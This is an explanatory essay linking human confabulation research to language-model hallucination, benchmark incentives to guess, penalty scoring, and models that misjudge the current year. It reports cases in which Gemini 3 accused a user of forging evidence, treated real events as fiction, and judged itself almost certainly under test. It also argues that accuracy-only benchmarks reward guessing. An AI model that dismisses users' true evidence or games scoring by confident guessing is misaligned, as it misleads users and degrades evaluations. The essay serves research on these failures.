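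Gianfranco Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery, a standard test with 11 measures, includes two sets of questions to which the normal reply is "I don't know". One set is about facts, for example "Who was the President of Mexico in 1975?" The other is about the patient's own life, for example "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" The rest of the test covers the patient's past, their orientation in the present, their plans and their general knowledge about the world.

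According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, confabulating patients answer "I don't know" to questions where that is the right answer, just as healthy people and other amnesic patients do. They conclude that the data disconfirm the gap-filling hypothesis, which holds that patients confabulate to fill gaps in their memory. A patient may describe a day at the office that never happened and then say "I don't know" when asked about a day in 1985, even though both are gaps in the patient's memory.

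The result counts against a general urge to fill gaps. It counts less against the embarrassment part of the hypothesis, because hardly anyone would be embarrassed at forgetting what they did on a particular Wednesday decades ago, though they might be at forgetting yesterday. The fake questions test this part better, since a patient could feel that they ought to have heard of Princess Lolita.

There are also exceptions. Kopelman gives Confabulation Battery scores for C, the man who thought it was 1976, and for another patient, AB:

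| Type of question | C | AB | Healthy average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events in the patient's own life | 11 | 15.3 | 0 |
| Time and place | 9 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Own life, normal reply "I don't know" | 5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Facts, normal reply "I don't know" | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |

Both patients scored above the healthy average on unanswerable questions about their own lives, which is unexpected given Dalla Barba and La Corte's summary. But they scored about twice as high on ordinary questions about their lives as on the unanswerable ones, and slightly below the healthy average on unanswerable questions about facts. A general urge to fill gaps would not produce this pattern. Another patient in Kopelman's comparison, who had frontal damage, scored 5 on the unanswerable personal questions and 0 on the ordinary ones, so high scores on the two kinds of question may have separate causes.

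A patient called M.L. is a clearer exception. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which she confabulated equally often however hard the question was. She said she had boarded a ship in Lyons, which is far inland, and sailed to Great Britain. When the researchers asked a deliberately impossible question, what job Baudelaire's sister had, she answered "tailor", while the healthy participants said they didn't know. Dalla Barba himself, with a colleague, used the question about March 13, 1985 as the title of a case study of "confabulatory hypermnesia", an apparent excess of memory.

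These cases show that confabulators do sometimes answer such questions. Schnider's middle position seems right. He accepts that gap-filling accounts for some momentary confabulations (false remarks in conversation), but he found no link between gap-filling and either disorientation or behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. He allows that gap-filling may still influence what patients' false ideas are about and how readily they talk about them.

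### What patients do confabulate about

Borsutzky, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008), in *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, interviewed 42 people with long-term Korsakoff's syndrome using a standard set of questions about several kinds of memory. The patients confabulated more than healthy people overall, and most when asked about events in their own lives. The sample is large for research on confabulation, and the finding agrees with what doctors report from the wards.

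Patients are particularly likely to confabulate when asked about yesterday. Dalla Barba and La Corte note that patients in hospital often describe a routine from before their illness, such as going to work or having dinner at home "as usual". To test Dalla Barba's idea that patients mistake habits for single events, his group had people study some items once and others four times, then gave them a recognition task. Confabulating patients mistook the repeated items for ones they had seen once, but other amnesic patients did not.

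The idea doesn't fully explain why patients say "I don't know" when asked about March 13, 1985. A patient could say that he went to work that day too, and he would be more likely to be right than when he says it about yesterday. Perhaps an exact date from long ago doesn't bring any routine to mind. Or perhaps most patients keep a sense of what a person can be expected to remember, even when they can no longer judge their own memories of the previous day.

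The word-list results suggest another reason for wrong answers. Schnider and colleagues found that patients who recalled more false words also recalled more true ones after a delay (ρ = 0.76, P = 0.005) and did better at listing words quickly (ρ = 0.51, P = 0.048). The researchers suggest that these patients search a poor memory more widely, which turns up more true words but also more false ones. The researchers don't think a good memory causes confabulation, since healthy people would then confabulate most. A patient who says every word that comes to mind will do better on a test that counts only correct words, and so will a language model that always gives an answer.

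### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Most confabulating patients would probably have said "I don't know" to a question like this.

Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in two steps. First, they show that a model will produce some false statements after pretraining, its initial training on text, even if that text contains no errors. The proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. If there are E false statements of some kind, a statement is classified as true when the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E. The test for this classifier draws half its statements from the true ones, in proportion to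 how often they occur in the training text, and half from the false ones, all equally likely.

Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the judge wrongly accepts it, then the model must generate it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice its share of the test. The judge can also wrongly reject valid statements. In that case the model gives each of them a low probability, and if the model is calibrated, most of the missing probability has to go to false statements instead. Together these give

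error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays V/E is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No judge can recognize the right date if it never appeared in the training text and follows no pattern, so a calibrated model has to get many such birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

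The proof doesn't show that errors are inevitable in a finished assistant. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, although it is badly calibrated by the proof's definition. Post-training could in principle teach a model to give that answer only when it doesn't know. OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, makes the same point in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*.

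The second step explains why post-training hasn't fixed the problem. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so answering scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. A blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns about 0.003 points more on average than admitting ignorance.

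Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit, but its scoring guide suggests that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. Their journal article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini slightly higher, but o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

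Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may favour models that guess. The gap-filling idea therefore describes language models better than it describes most patients, although the pressure to guess comes from test scores rather than embarrassment. The argument shows that guessing improves the score, but not how much of any particular model's overconfidence comes from the way developers test it.

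### A penalty for wrong answers

The obvious repair is to take points away for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. With a probability p of being right, a model that answers can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

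p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0,

and the terms in pt cancel, which leaves p > t. So a model maximizes its score by answering only when it is more than t confident, provided that its confidence is accurate.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, which is a mistake, and the 2026 article gives 3.) A model that is 80% confident can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are equally good. Higher penalties make more guesses unprofitable:

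| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea that several national student exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large.

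Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. When the question didn't mention scoring, Gemini got 71% right and averaged 0.43 with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which means it got about 28% wrong and abstained on only 1%. The same calculation for Claude gives 37% right, 30% wrong and 33% abstentions. Both models face the same public tests, so pressure from those tests can't be the only influence on how often a model guesses.

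With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22, and all four models abstained more as the penalty grew. But with penalties of 3 and 9, every model's average score was negative, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

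The researchers also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With no rule in the question, this cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With the rule stated, a model using the method did better at every penalty, though when there was no penalty it chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

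Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A more basic problem is that the rule discourages only low-confidence answers, and a model can be confident but wrong about its own situation. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 99% confident that the year is 2024 would expect 0.99 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.96 points for that answer, so it would give the answer whatever the real year was.

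### What happens before the first word

Several groups have studied the mechanisms inside models that determine whether they answer a question or abstain. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. It identified features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how they affect one another. It found that a "can't answer" response is active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features for known people or things suppress this response and the model answers.

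The mechanism can go wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the "can't answer" response even if the model lacks the fact the user wants. Familiarity also misleads Schnider's patients in the second run of the picture task, but they correctly remember a picture and misplace it in time, whereas the model may have no memory of the fact.

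Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a somewhat different pattern in ten other models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model produces its first token, it scores every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", from the highest score of any token that would begin an answer. A positive difference predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the difference matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time.

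When an answerable and an unanswerable question were paired at random, the difference was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models' internal activity contained information about whether they could answer. Even so, the difference was zero or positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

A text passes through a model's layers in order, and the components that favoured answering acted mostly in the earlier ones. Components that favoured abstaining acted later and often failed to reverse the lean towards an answer. Even multiplying their output by 1,000 hardly changed the wrong decisions to answer. A small separate program used the activity of both kinds of component to decide whether to answer, and it was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the difference.

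Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked whether the choice could be changed from outside. He wrote 784 questions and gave them to several small models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B. Some were about well-known facts from before the training cutoff and some about events after it. Others were about obscure facts that were probably in the training data but that he expected the model to get wrong, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. (It was Rod Steiger.)

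Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about the period after the cutoff, nearly all of which named a year. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never refused one. It seems to have refused in response to recent dates rather than to its own ignorance. Even a recent date did not reliably trigger a refusal, since the model gave wrong answers to 246 of the 488 questions about later events. Kazei wrote many of these questions to draw refusals, so the refusal rate would probably be lower with ordinary questions.

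Kazei then changed the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the question just before the first token of the answer. This list can be treated as a point in space, which a change moves in some direction. Moving it in any of three quite different directions made most wrong answers begin like a refusal, usually with the word "As". Only about a third of these replies went on to refuse, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening produced refusals at the same rate. Moving the point the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers, while correct answers stayed correct. Kazei concludes that these directions control how the reply opens and have little to do with whether the model knows the fact.

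Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline by default, whereas Kazei suggests that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and confabulates when it lacks the fact. The difference may come from post-training. Llama 3's developers included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been getting confidently wrong, and the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe nothing similar. Of the three small models Kazei compared, Llama 3.2 also had the strongest internal signal of whether its answer would be right. This fits the idea that models have to learn when to say "I don't know", though the evidence is weak because the comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways.

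### Kopelman's types in a small model

*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, applied Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This 1.5-billion-parameter model can write out its reasoning before it answers. The study used 200 of the model's responses to trivia questions and compared responses with reasoning on and off.

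With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted all of them, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. The study classed 29% of the responses as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked ones. A test that measured only accuracy would show a large improvement. If right answers scored 1, refusals 0 and all other attempts −1, the average score would fall from −0.25 to −0.66. But the share of attempts that were right also rose, from about 10% to 17%.

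The study doesn't use "spontaneous" and "provoked" quite as clinicians use them for patients. It measured how confident the model's wording was, how elaborate its answer was, and how far its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. It then called the confident, elaborate errors spontaneous and the briefer ones provoked. Every response followed a trivia question, so by the usual definition all the confabulations were provoked. In 1996, Schnider and colleagues had criticized earlier researchers for the same practice of making elaborateness part of the definition of spontaneous confabulation, when the two need not go together. Reasoning also makes a model write more, which could by itself make its errors look more elaborate.

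The labels agreed fairly well with a person's judgement on 50 examples (κ = 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). But the sample was small. If the 200 responses were split evenly between the two settings, the 66% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That is too small to explain the change from mostly refusing to always answering, but it makes the division of that 66% into 29% and 37% quite uncertain.

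This result doesn't establish that reasoning makes language models confabulate. The study tested one very small model that its developers had trained to reason, so turning reasoning off may have put it in a situation for which it had little training. Kazei tested a model of about the same size, Qwen3-1.7B, also with reasoning off, and it refused only 19% of his questions. His questions were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that small models without reasoning don't generally refuse at a high rate. Large-scale evaluations cited by Nguyen and colleagues found that longer reasoning doesn't reliably teach models to abstain, which is a weaker claim than that it stops them from abstaining.

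## Gemini 3 and the year it would not accept

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 insisted that the year was 2024 and explained away all the contrary evidence its user offered. A penalty for wrong answers can't prevent this kind of confident error.

The user was the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) dates his test to 17 November, a day before the release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces Karpathy's account. Karpathy told the model that it was 2025, and it replied that he must be trying to trick it. He gave it articles and images from "the future", and it called them all fake. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-generated and listed the "dead giveaways". It also cited tiny details in the Google Image Search thumbnails he showed it as signs that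 an AI had made them.

Karpathy then realized that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the internet and conceded that he had been right. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model apologized.

Karpathy suspected that Google had given him an earlier version with a stale system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model had some reason to favour it over a user's claim, and the incident reveals little about the model itself. But other users soon saw much the same behaviour with the correct date in the prompt, so a stale prompt is probably not the main explanation.

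### The present as fiction

One of those users was Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI and asked Gemini 3 to edit it. Google shows users a summary of the reasoning text the model generates before it answers. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but according to the summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model had to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It also thought GPT-5, which was then three months old, was made up. The edits Blair received contained no hint of this.

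Jeff Kaufman (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, found the same pattern three months later. He asked who led the US Department of War, and Gemini 3 correctly named Pete Hegseth. Its reasoning summary, however, described the search results behind that answer as "throwing up red flags" because they came from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. The prompt for another question included the date, 12 February 2026. Like the search results, the date should have settled what year it was, but the summary cited it as further evidence that the whole exchange was a test.

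Kaufman reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually, so a test that looked only at final answers would miss most of these errors. Some do reach the user, however. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, raoul (2026) describes showing the model a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model treated the date as a bug, tried to fix it and rejected his correction. In another forum post, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, the model in Google's coding tool offered to add references to a user's website, but every link it supplied was dead. Asked about this, it replied that 2026 was in the future. That may be why the links were dead, but a model's account of why it did something is weak evidence.

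### Bing's chatbot and Avatar

The best-known earlier case dates from February 2023, when Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. A user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. It added that the current date was 12 February 2023, "which is before December 16, 2022."

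The chatbot had the current date but got the comparison wrong. It then dropped the date but kept its conclusion, saying it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user said his phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or had the wrong settings. It later told him, "You have not been a good user". The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* notes that the chatbot gave the right date when users simply asked for it.

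Like Henry's story about adopting his children, the claim that the phone was faulty was a second falsehood that explained away evidence against the first. But Bing's error seems to have started differently, since Bing first stated the correct date and Gemini began by rejecting it.

Google's previous model, Gemini 2.5, had the problem too. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), one user described sharing a security camera picture and being told that its year was wrong. After some argument, the model accepted that the user had information from 2025 but still gave the current date as April 2024, so it concluded that the user was sending messages from the future. Another user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in Google's chat app but not in AI Studio, its site for developers. A reply attributed the difference to the app's tools, which let the model look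 up the date.

### Models in 2026

Newer models still make the error. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* measured what it calls date confusion, using 800 prompts that asked a model to summarize documents dated 2026. A second model checked the reasoning and answer for doubt that the year was 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, a faster member of the Gemini 3 family, expressed such doubt, but Olmo 3, an open model from another developer, did not.

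Other companies' models have the same problem. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test and found the same disbelief in Google's open Gemma models, but not much more of it than in Qwen, a Chinese model. The AI vendor Opper has published debates in which several models try to agree on the year. In one, *AI Roundtable Debate*, GPT-5.4 and the search-based model Sonar Pro answered 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 2024, and Kimi K2.5 answered that the year was unknown. Claude Opus 4.6 voted for 2025 and called Sonar Pro's citation of a page dated 26 March 2026 suspicious, because the citation might be a hallucination or the search system might be returning "future-dated content". In a later Opper debate, *What year is it today?*, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 held to 2024 and called GPT-5.5's answer of 15 May 2026 "suspiciously precise".

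Individual transcripts show that recent models from at least three developers can argue confidently that a correct date is wrong, but they can't show how often this happens. The models in a debate may also have had different information in their contexts.

Sometimes a web search is enough to prevent the error. When ChatGPT denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, its weights were about 15 months out of date. Columbia Journalism Review's researchers asked it the same question two days after the event, and it searched the web and answered correctly. Its training data can't have changed much in two days, so the researchers attribute the error to inconsistency in when the model searches. A model that assumed the present was well past its training cutoff would have better grounds for searching before denying that something had happened.

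### Estimating the date without a clock

A model with no date in its context can still make a good estimate. Developers need time to finish and test a model after its data end, and people then use it for months or years. If use is spread evenly over some period, the average conversation takes place at

training cutoff + delay before release + half the period of use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives a training cutoff of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5, and TechTarget gives a release date of 7 August 2025, just over ten months later. If people use the model evenly for a year after its release, the average conversation takes place around 5 February 2026, a little more than 16 months after the cutoff. About 40% of conversations fall in 2025 and 60% in 2026. None fall in 2024, the year the model would give if it treated the end of its training data as the present.

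The estimate should come with a 90% range of 25 August 2025 to 20 July 2026, which leaves out the first and last 5% of that year. This range is too narrow, because the year of use is only an assumption. OpenAI soon recommended GPT-5.1 instead, which would concentrate use in the early months. But it also lets developers stay on a fixed version of GPT-5, which would spread use over a longer period. If people used the model evenly for two years, the average date of use would be August 2026.

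GPT-5 also can't learn its own release date from training data that end ten months earlier, so it would have to estimate the date from earlier models. GPT-4o's data ended in October 2023, and OpenAI released it six to seven months later, on 13 May 2024. Assuming the same delay, GPT-5 would estimate that its average conversation takes place in October 2025, which is four months too early but much closer than 2024. It could reasonably tell a user that the year is probably 2026 but could well be 2025, and that a calendar would confirm which.

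The delay between cutoff and release varies between models, so no single correction works for all of them. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5, which the company released that June, so the delay was less than half of GPT-5's. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) observed that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. It also warns that a model may have information about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, since developers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

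Claude Opus 4.6 chose 2025 as the current year. But its training data ran to August 2025, so even a delay of just over four months before its release would put all its conversations in 2026.

### Why the guess comes out too early

A model has to know roughly where its training data end before it can add anything to that date, and the data make the end look earlier than it is. People go on writing about a month's events long after the month is over, in reviews, court judgments, encyclopedia articles and passing references. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all the text about a month appears within a year, and half of the remainder in each year after that. A training set would then contain the following share of the text about each month:

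| Time between the month and the cutoff | Share of the text in the training set |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 16% |
| 6 months | 29% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 2 years | 75% |
| 3 years | 88% |

The training data includes some text from the last few months before the cutoff, but not much. A model that estimated its cutoff from where the text becomes sparse would place it too early.

Some evidence indicates that real training data covers different periods unevenly. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions generated from daily news, and every model's accuracy fell faster from around September 2021. The paper suggests that common training collections contain more text about the period before then, and that many websites began to block data-gathering programs after ChatGPT became popular. Blocking would leave a gap that later writing only partly fills. Newspaper articles needn't thin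 out in this way, since journalists write them as events happen. *Dated Data* (2024) found that several older models became worse at predicting New York Times articles in early 2020, when the web pages in their training data stopped.

Models tend to place their own cutoffs too early. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), for example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, but its developer gives January 2025. This kind of error carries over into a model's estimate of the current date. If GPT-5 assumed its training data ended in March 2024 and correctly added 16 months, it would arrive at July 2025, before its own release. If it added nothing, it would be almost two years behind.

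*The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2025) gives Gemini 3's data cutoff as January 2025, so if the model simply treated the last month of its data as the present, its output should have been 2025. But its data would have included very little text about that month and a great deal about 2024, which could explain why its output was 2024.

Sparse data about recent months can't explain the disbelief, though. Google DeepMind trained several copies of the pre-fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training set, varying only the example answers. The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers doubted that it was 2026, but the copy trained on Olmo's original answers did not. Both copies started with the same weights, so they had the same cutoff and equally little data about recent months. The test measured expressed doubt, so the second copy might still have guessed an old year if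 asked what year it was.

For 734 of the prompts, either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest produced the doubt, while using Olmo's for these and Gemini's for the rest removed it. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind interprets this to mean that the doubt comes most strongly from answers about dates, but fits the rest of Gemini's answers well enough to persist when those are removed. Gemini 3 Flash may therefore have picked up its scepticism from an older model's answers, though that would not explain where the older model got it.

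### Why more evidence didn't help

The model kept calling Karpathy's evidence fake as he added more. This can happen even when a model weighs the evidence correctly, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a model considers three possibilities: it is 2024 and the user is sincere, it is 2024 and the user is forging evidence, or it is 2025. It gives forgery a probability of 1% and 2025 only 0.01%.

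The user now supplies an article dated November 2025. A sincere user in 2024 couldn't have one, so the first possibility drops out. A forger would produce such an article, and so would someone who really lives in 2025. If the article is equally likely in both cases, then

odds of 2025 against forgery = (0.01% / 1%) × 1 = 1 to 100.

The probability of forgery has risen from 1% to 99%. Showing the model a second article, or a tenth, doesn't change this, because a forger who made one would make more. If the model also thinks it sees a giveaway that is twice as likely to appear in a fake as in a real article, the odds that the article is real fall to 1 to 200. Given this calculation, we would expect the accusations against Karpathy.

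Changing only the initial probability of 2025 reverses the result:

| Possibility | Low initial probability for 2025 | After the article | High initial probability for 2025 | After the article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, sincere user | 98.99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 2024, forged evidence | 1% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 2025 | 0.01% | 1% | 98% | 99% |

Both cases start with a 1% probability of forgery and give the article the same weight as evidence, so the mistake is in the first step, where the model gives almost no probability to any date after its training data. The high probability for a later date is correct for a model whose data end in January 2025, since nobody could have used it in 2024. The lawyer in Schnider's hospital likewise interpreted Schnider's badge to fit a false starting point, although Schnider traces her false starting point to a failure that occurs before reasoning.

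The calculation also suggests why the search tool made a difference. A user can forge an article much more easily than the results of a search that the model runs itself. If those results are 1,000 times as likely when the year is 2025 as when the user is forging evidence, the odds of 2025 rise from 1:100 to 10:1, or about 91%. But this works only if the suspected forger is the user. In Kaufman's examples, Gemini 3 also suspected that the search results were simulated, and evidence inside the conversation can do little against that suspicion because a tester who controls the whole environment could fake all of it.

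Blair speculates that Google trained Gemini 3 too heavily on evaluations, making it too quick to conclude that it is being tested. She reports that it often put the chance of being in a simulated environment above 99%. Some suspicion is reasonable, since developers do test models in invented scenarios. But even if Gemini 3 was right that it was being tested, that was no evidence that the year was 2024, because a finished model is always tested after its training data end.

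A model taught to believe whatever date it is told would be no better at telling true dates from false ones than a model that rejects every date, because neither model's reply would depend on whether the claim is true. The believing model would be right more often, since most people who mention the date have no reason to lie, but it would also agree that the year is 1985. An estimate like the one worked out for GPT-5 lets a model treat claims differently depending on how plausible they are. It could accept March 2026 on a user's word and reject June 2024 because it learned about later events in training. If a user said it was 2040, the model would have good reason to run a search.

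## How one model can hold two different current years

A language model that gives the right year when asked may still use verbs as if an earlier year were the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) measured models' current year both by the year they state and by the verbs they use. They found that changing the year a model states often barely changes how it uses verbs.

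### Asking for the year, and reading it from a verb

The researchers asked the model directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" They took its most probable answer to each and averaged the ten years to get the model's stated year.

The indirect test uses verb tense. Someone writing in 2023 would normally continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the researchers entered "In [year] there" for successive years and compared the combined probability of the past forms (was, were) with that of the present and future forms (is, are, will). The implied year is the first one for which the present and future forms are more probable.

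Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Year in the prompt | was, were | is, are, will | Other words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 2021 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| 2022 | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| 2023 | 41% | 52% | 7% |
| 2024 | 13% | 81% | 6% |

The implied year is 2023, even though the past forms still have 41% of the probability in that row. Present and future forms count together because "In 2025 there is" can continue with an election scheduled for later that year.

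The researchers applied the test to 13 base models, which have had no post-training. In every model, the five verb forms together received more than 90% of the probability on average, so ignoring other words loses little. Other phrasings also produced a shift from past to present, including sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2023".

### Dating the training data

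A base model's implied year is a good estimate of its training cutoff. The test returns whole years, and its average error across the 13 models was 0.85 years. It was exactly right for four models, off by one year for seven and off by two years for two. Eight of the nine wrong estimates were too early.

In a version of the test that also named a month, the models' average error was nine months. More than half of the total error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose verbs implied that it was January 2029, although its training data ended in December 2023. Without that model, the average would have been under five months.

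The older method from *Dated Data* was off by an average of 2.71 years on the same 13 models. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If it gave every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity would be 2. For *Dated Data*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They dated each model to the month whose versions it predicted best.

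When one version of Wikipedia dominates the training data, a model tends to predict that version best. The Pile, a public collection of training text, contains three copies of the March 2020 version, and models trained on it predicted versions from around that month best. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model predicted versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its data were versions from before 2023. Collections of web pages contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages, and the software that removes duplicates often misses copies that differ slightly.

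Old copies probably distort the verb-tense method less than the perplexity method. A page written in 2019 rarely mentions 2023, so it has little influence on how a model continues "In 2023 there". Both methods need a model's probabilities, and *LLMLagBench* notes that this restricts the perplexity method to open models.

The training data for OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, are public, so the Stanford researchers could check where the implied year came from. They counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples from the two stages of pre-training. The counts implied 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. Between the same two stages, the implied year of OLMo2-1B, the one-billion-parameter version, moved from 2021 to 2023, then stayed much the same through post-training.

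### Fine-tuning without any years

The stated year follows a different pattern. Before post-training, OLMo2-1B gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and assigned its answers an average probability of about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60%. 2023 was also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

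Fine-tuning could have had this effect by supplying the year or just by teaching the model to answer questions. To separate these explanations, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on two copies of the model, using all the original examples for one and only those with no number of 1000 or above for the other. This filter kept 76% of the examples and removed all that mentioned a year.

| Version of OLMo2-1B | Average stated year | Standard deviation | Average confidence |
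| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before post-training | 2011 | 15.0 | 6.1% |
| Fine-tuned by its developer | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned at Stanford | 2023 | 0 | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuned at Stanford without years | 2021 | 0 | 19.0% |

The copy trained on examples without years gave a year for nine of the ten prompts, and it was 2021 every time. Those examples contained many questions followed by direct answers, which was apparently enough to turn the model's scattered guesses into a single one.

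This model assigned its answer a probability of only 19%, yet it gave the same answer to all nine phrasings of the question, so a user who tried them might reasonably conclude that it knew the year. The other answers, with a combined probability of 81%, never appeared because the researchers always took the most probable one. Chatbots often pick answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, and asking the same question repeatedly would then have produced other answers too. Resampling, as in the semantic entropy method, could therefore reveal uncertainty that rephrasing the question doesn't.

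Confidence rose by about 13 percentage points when the examples contained no years, and was another 28.5 points higher when they did. So training on direct answers may explain most of the agreement between prompts, while the years explain more of the rise in confidence. The confidence was not justified in either case, because hardly anyone could have used a model during 2023 if its data ran up to December of that year, so the right probability for 2023 was close to zero.

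The examples also determine which year the model states. For eight more copies of the model, the researchers added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999 in the examples. When they added 200, the copy gave the year as 2223, and the other seven copies also came within a year of their targets.

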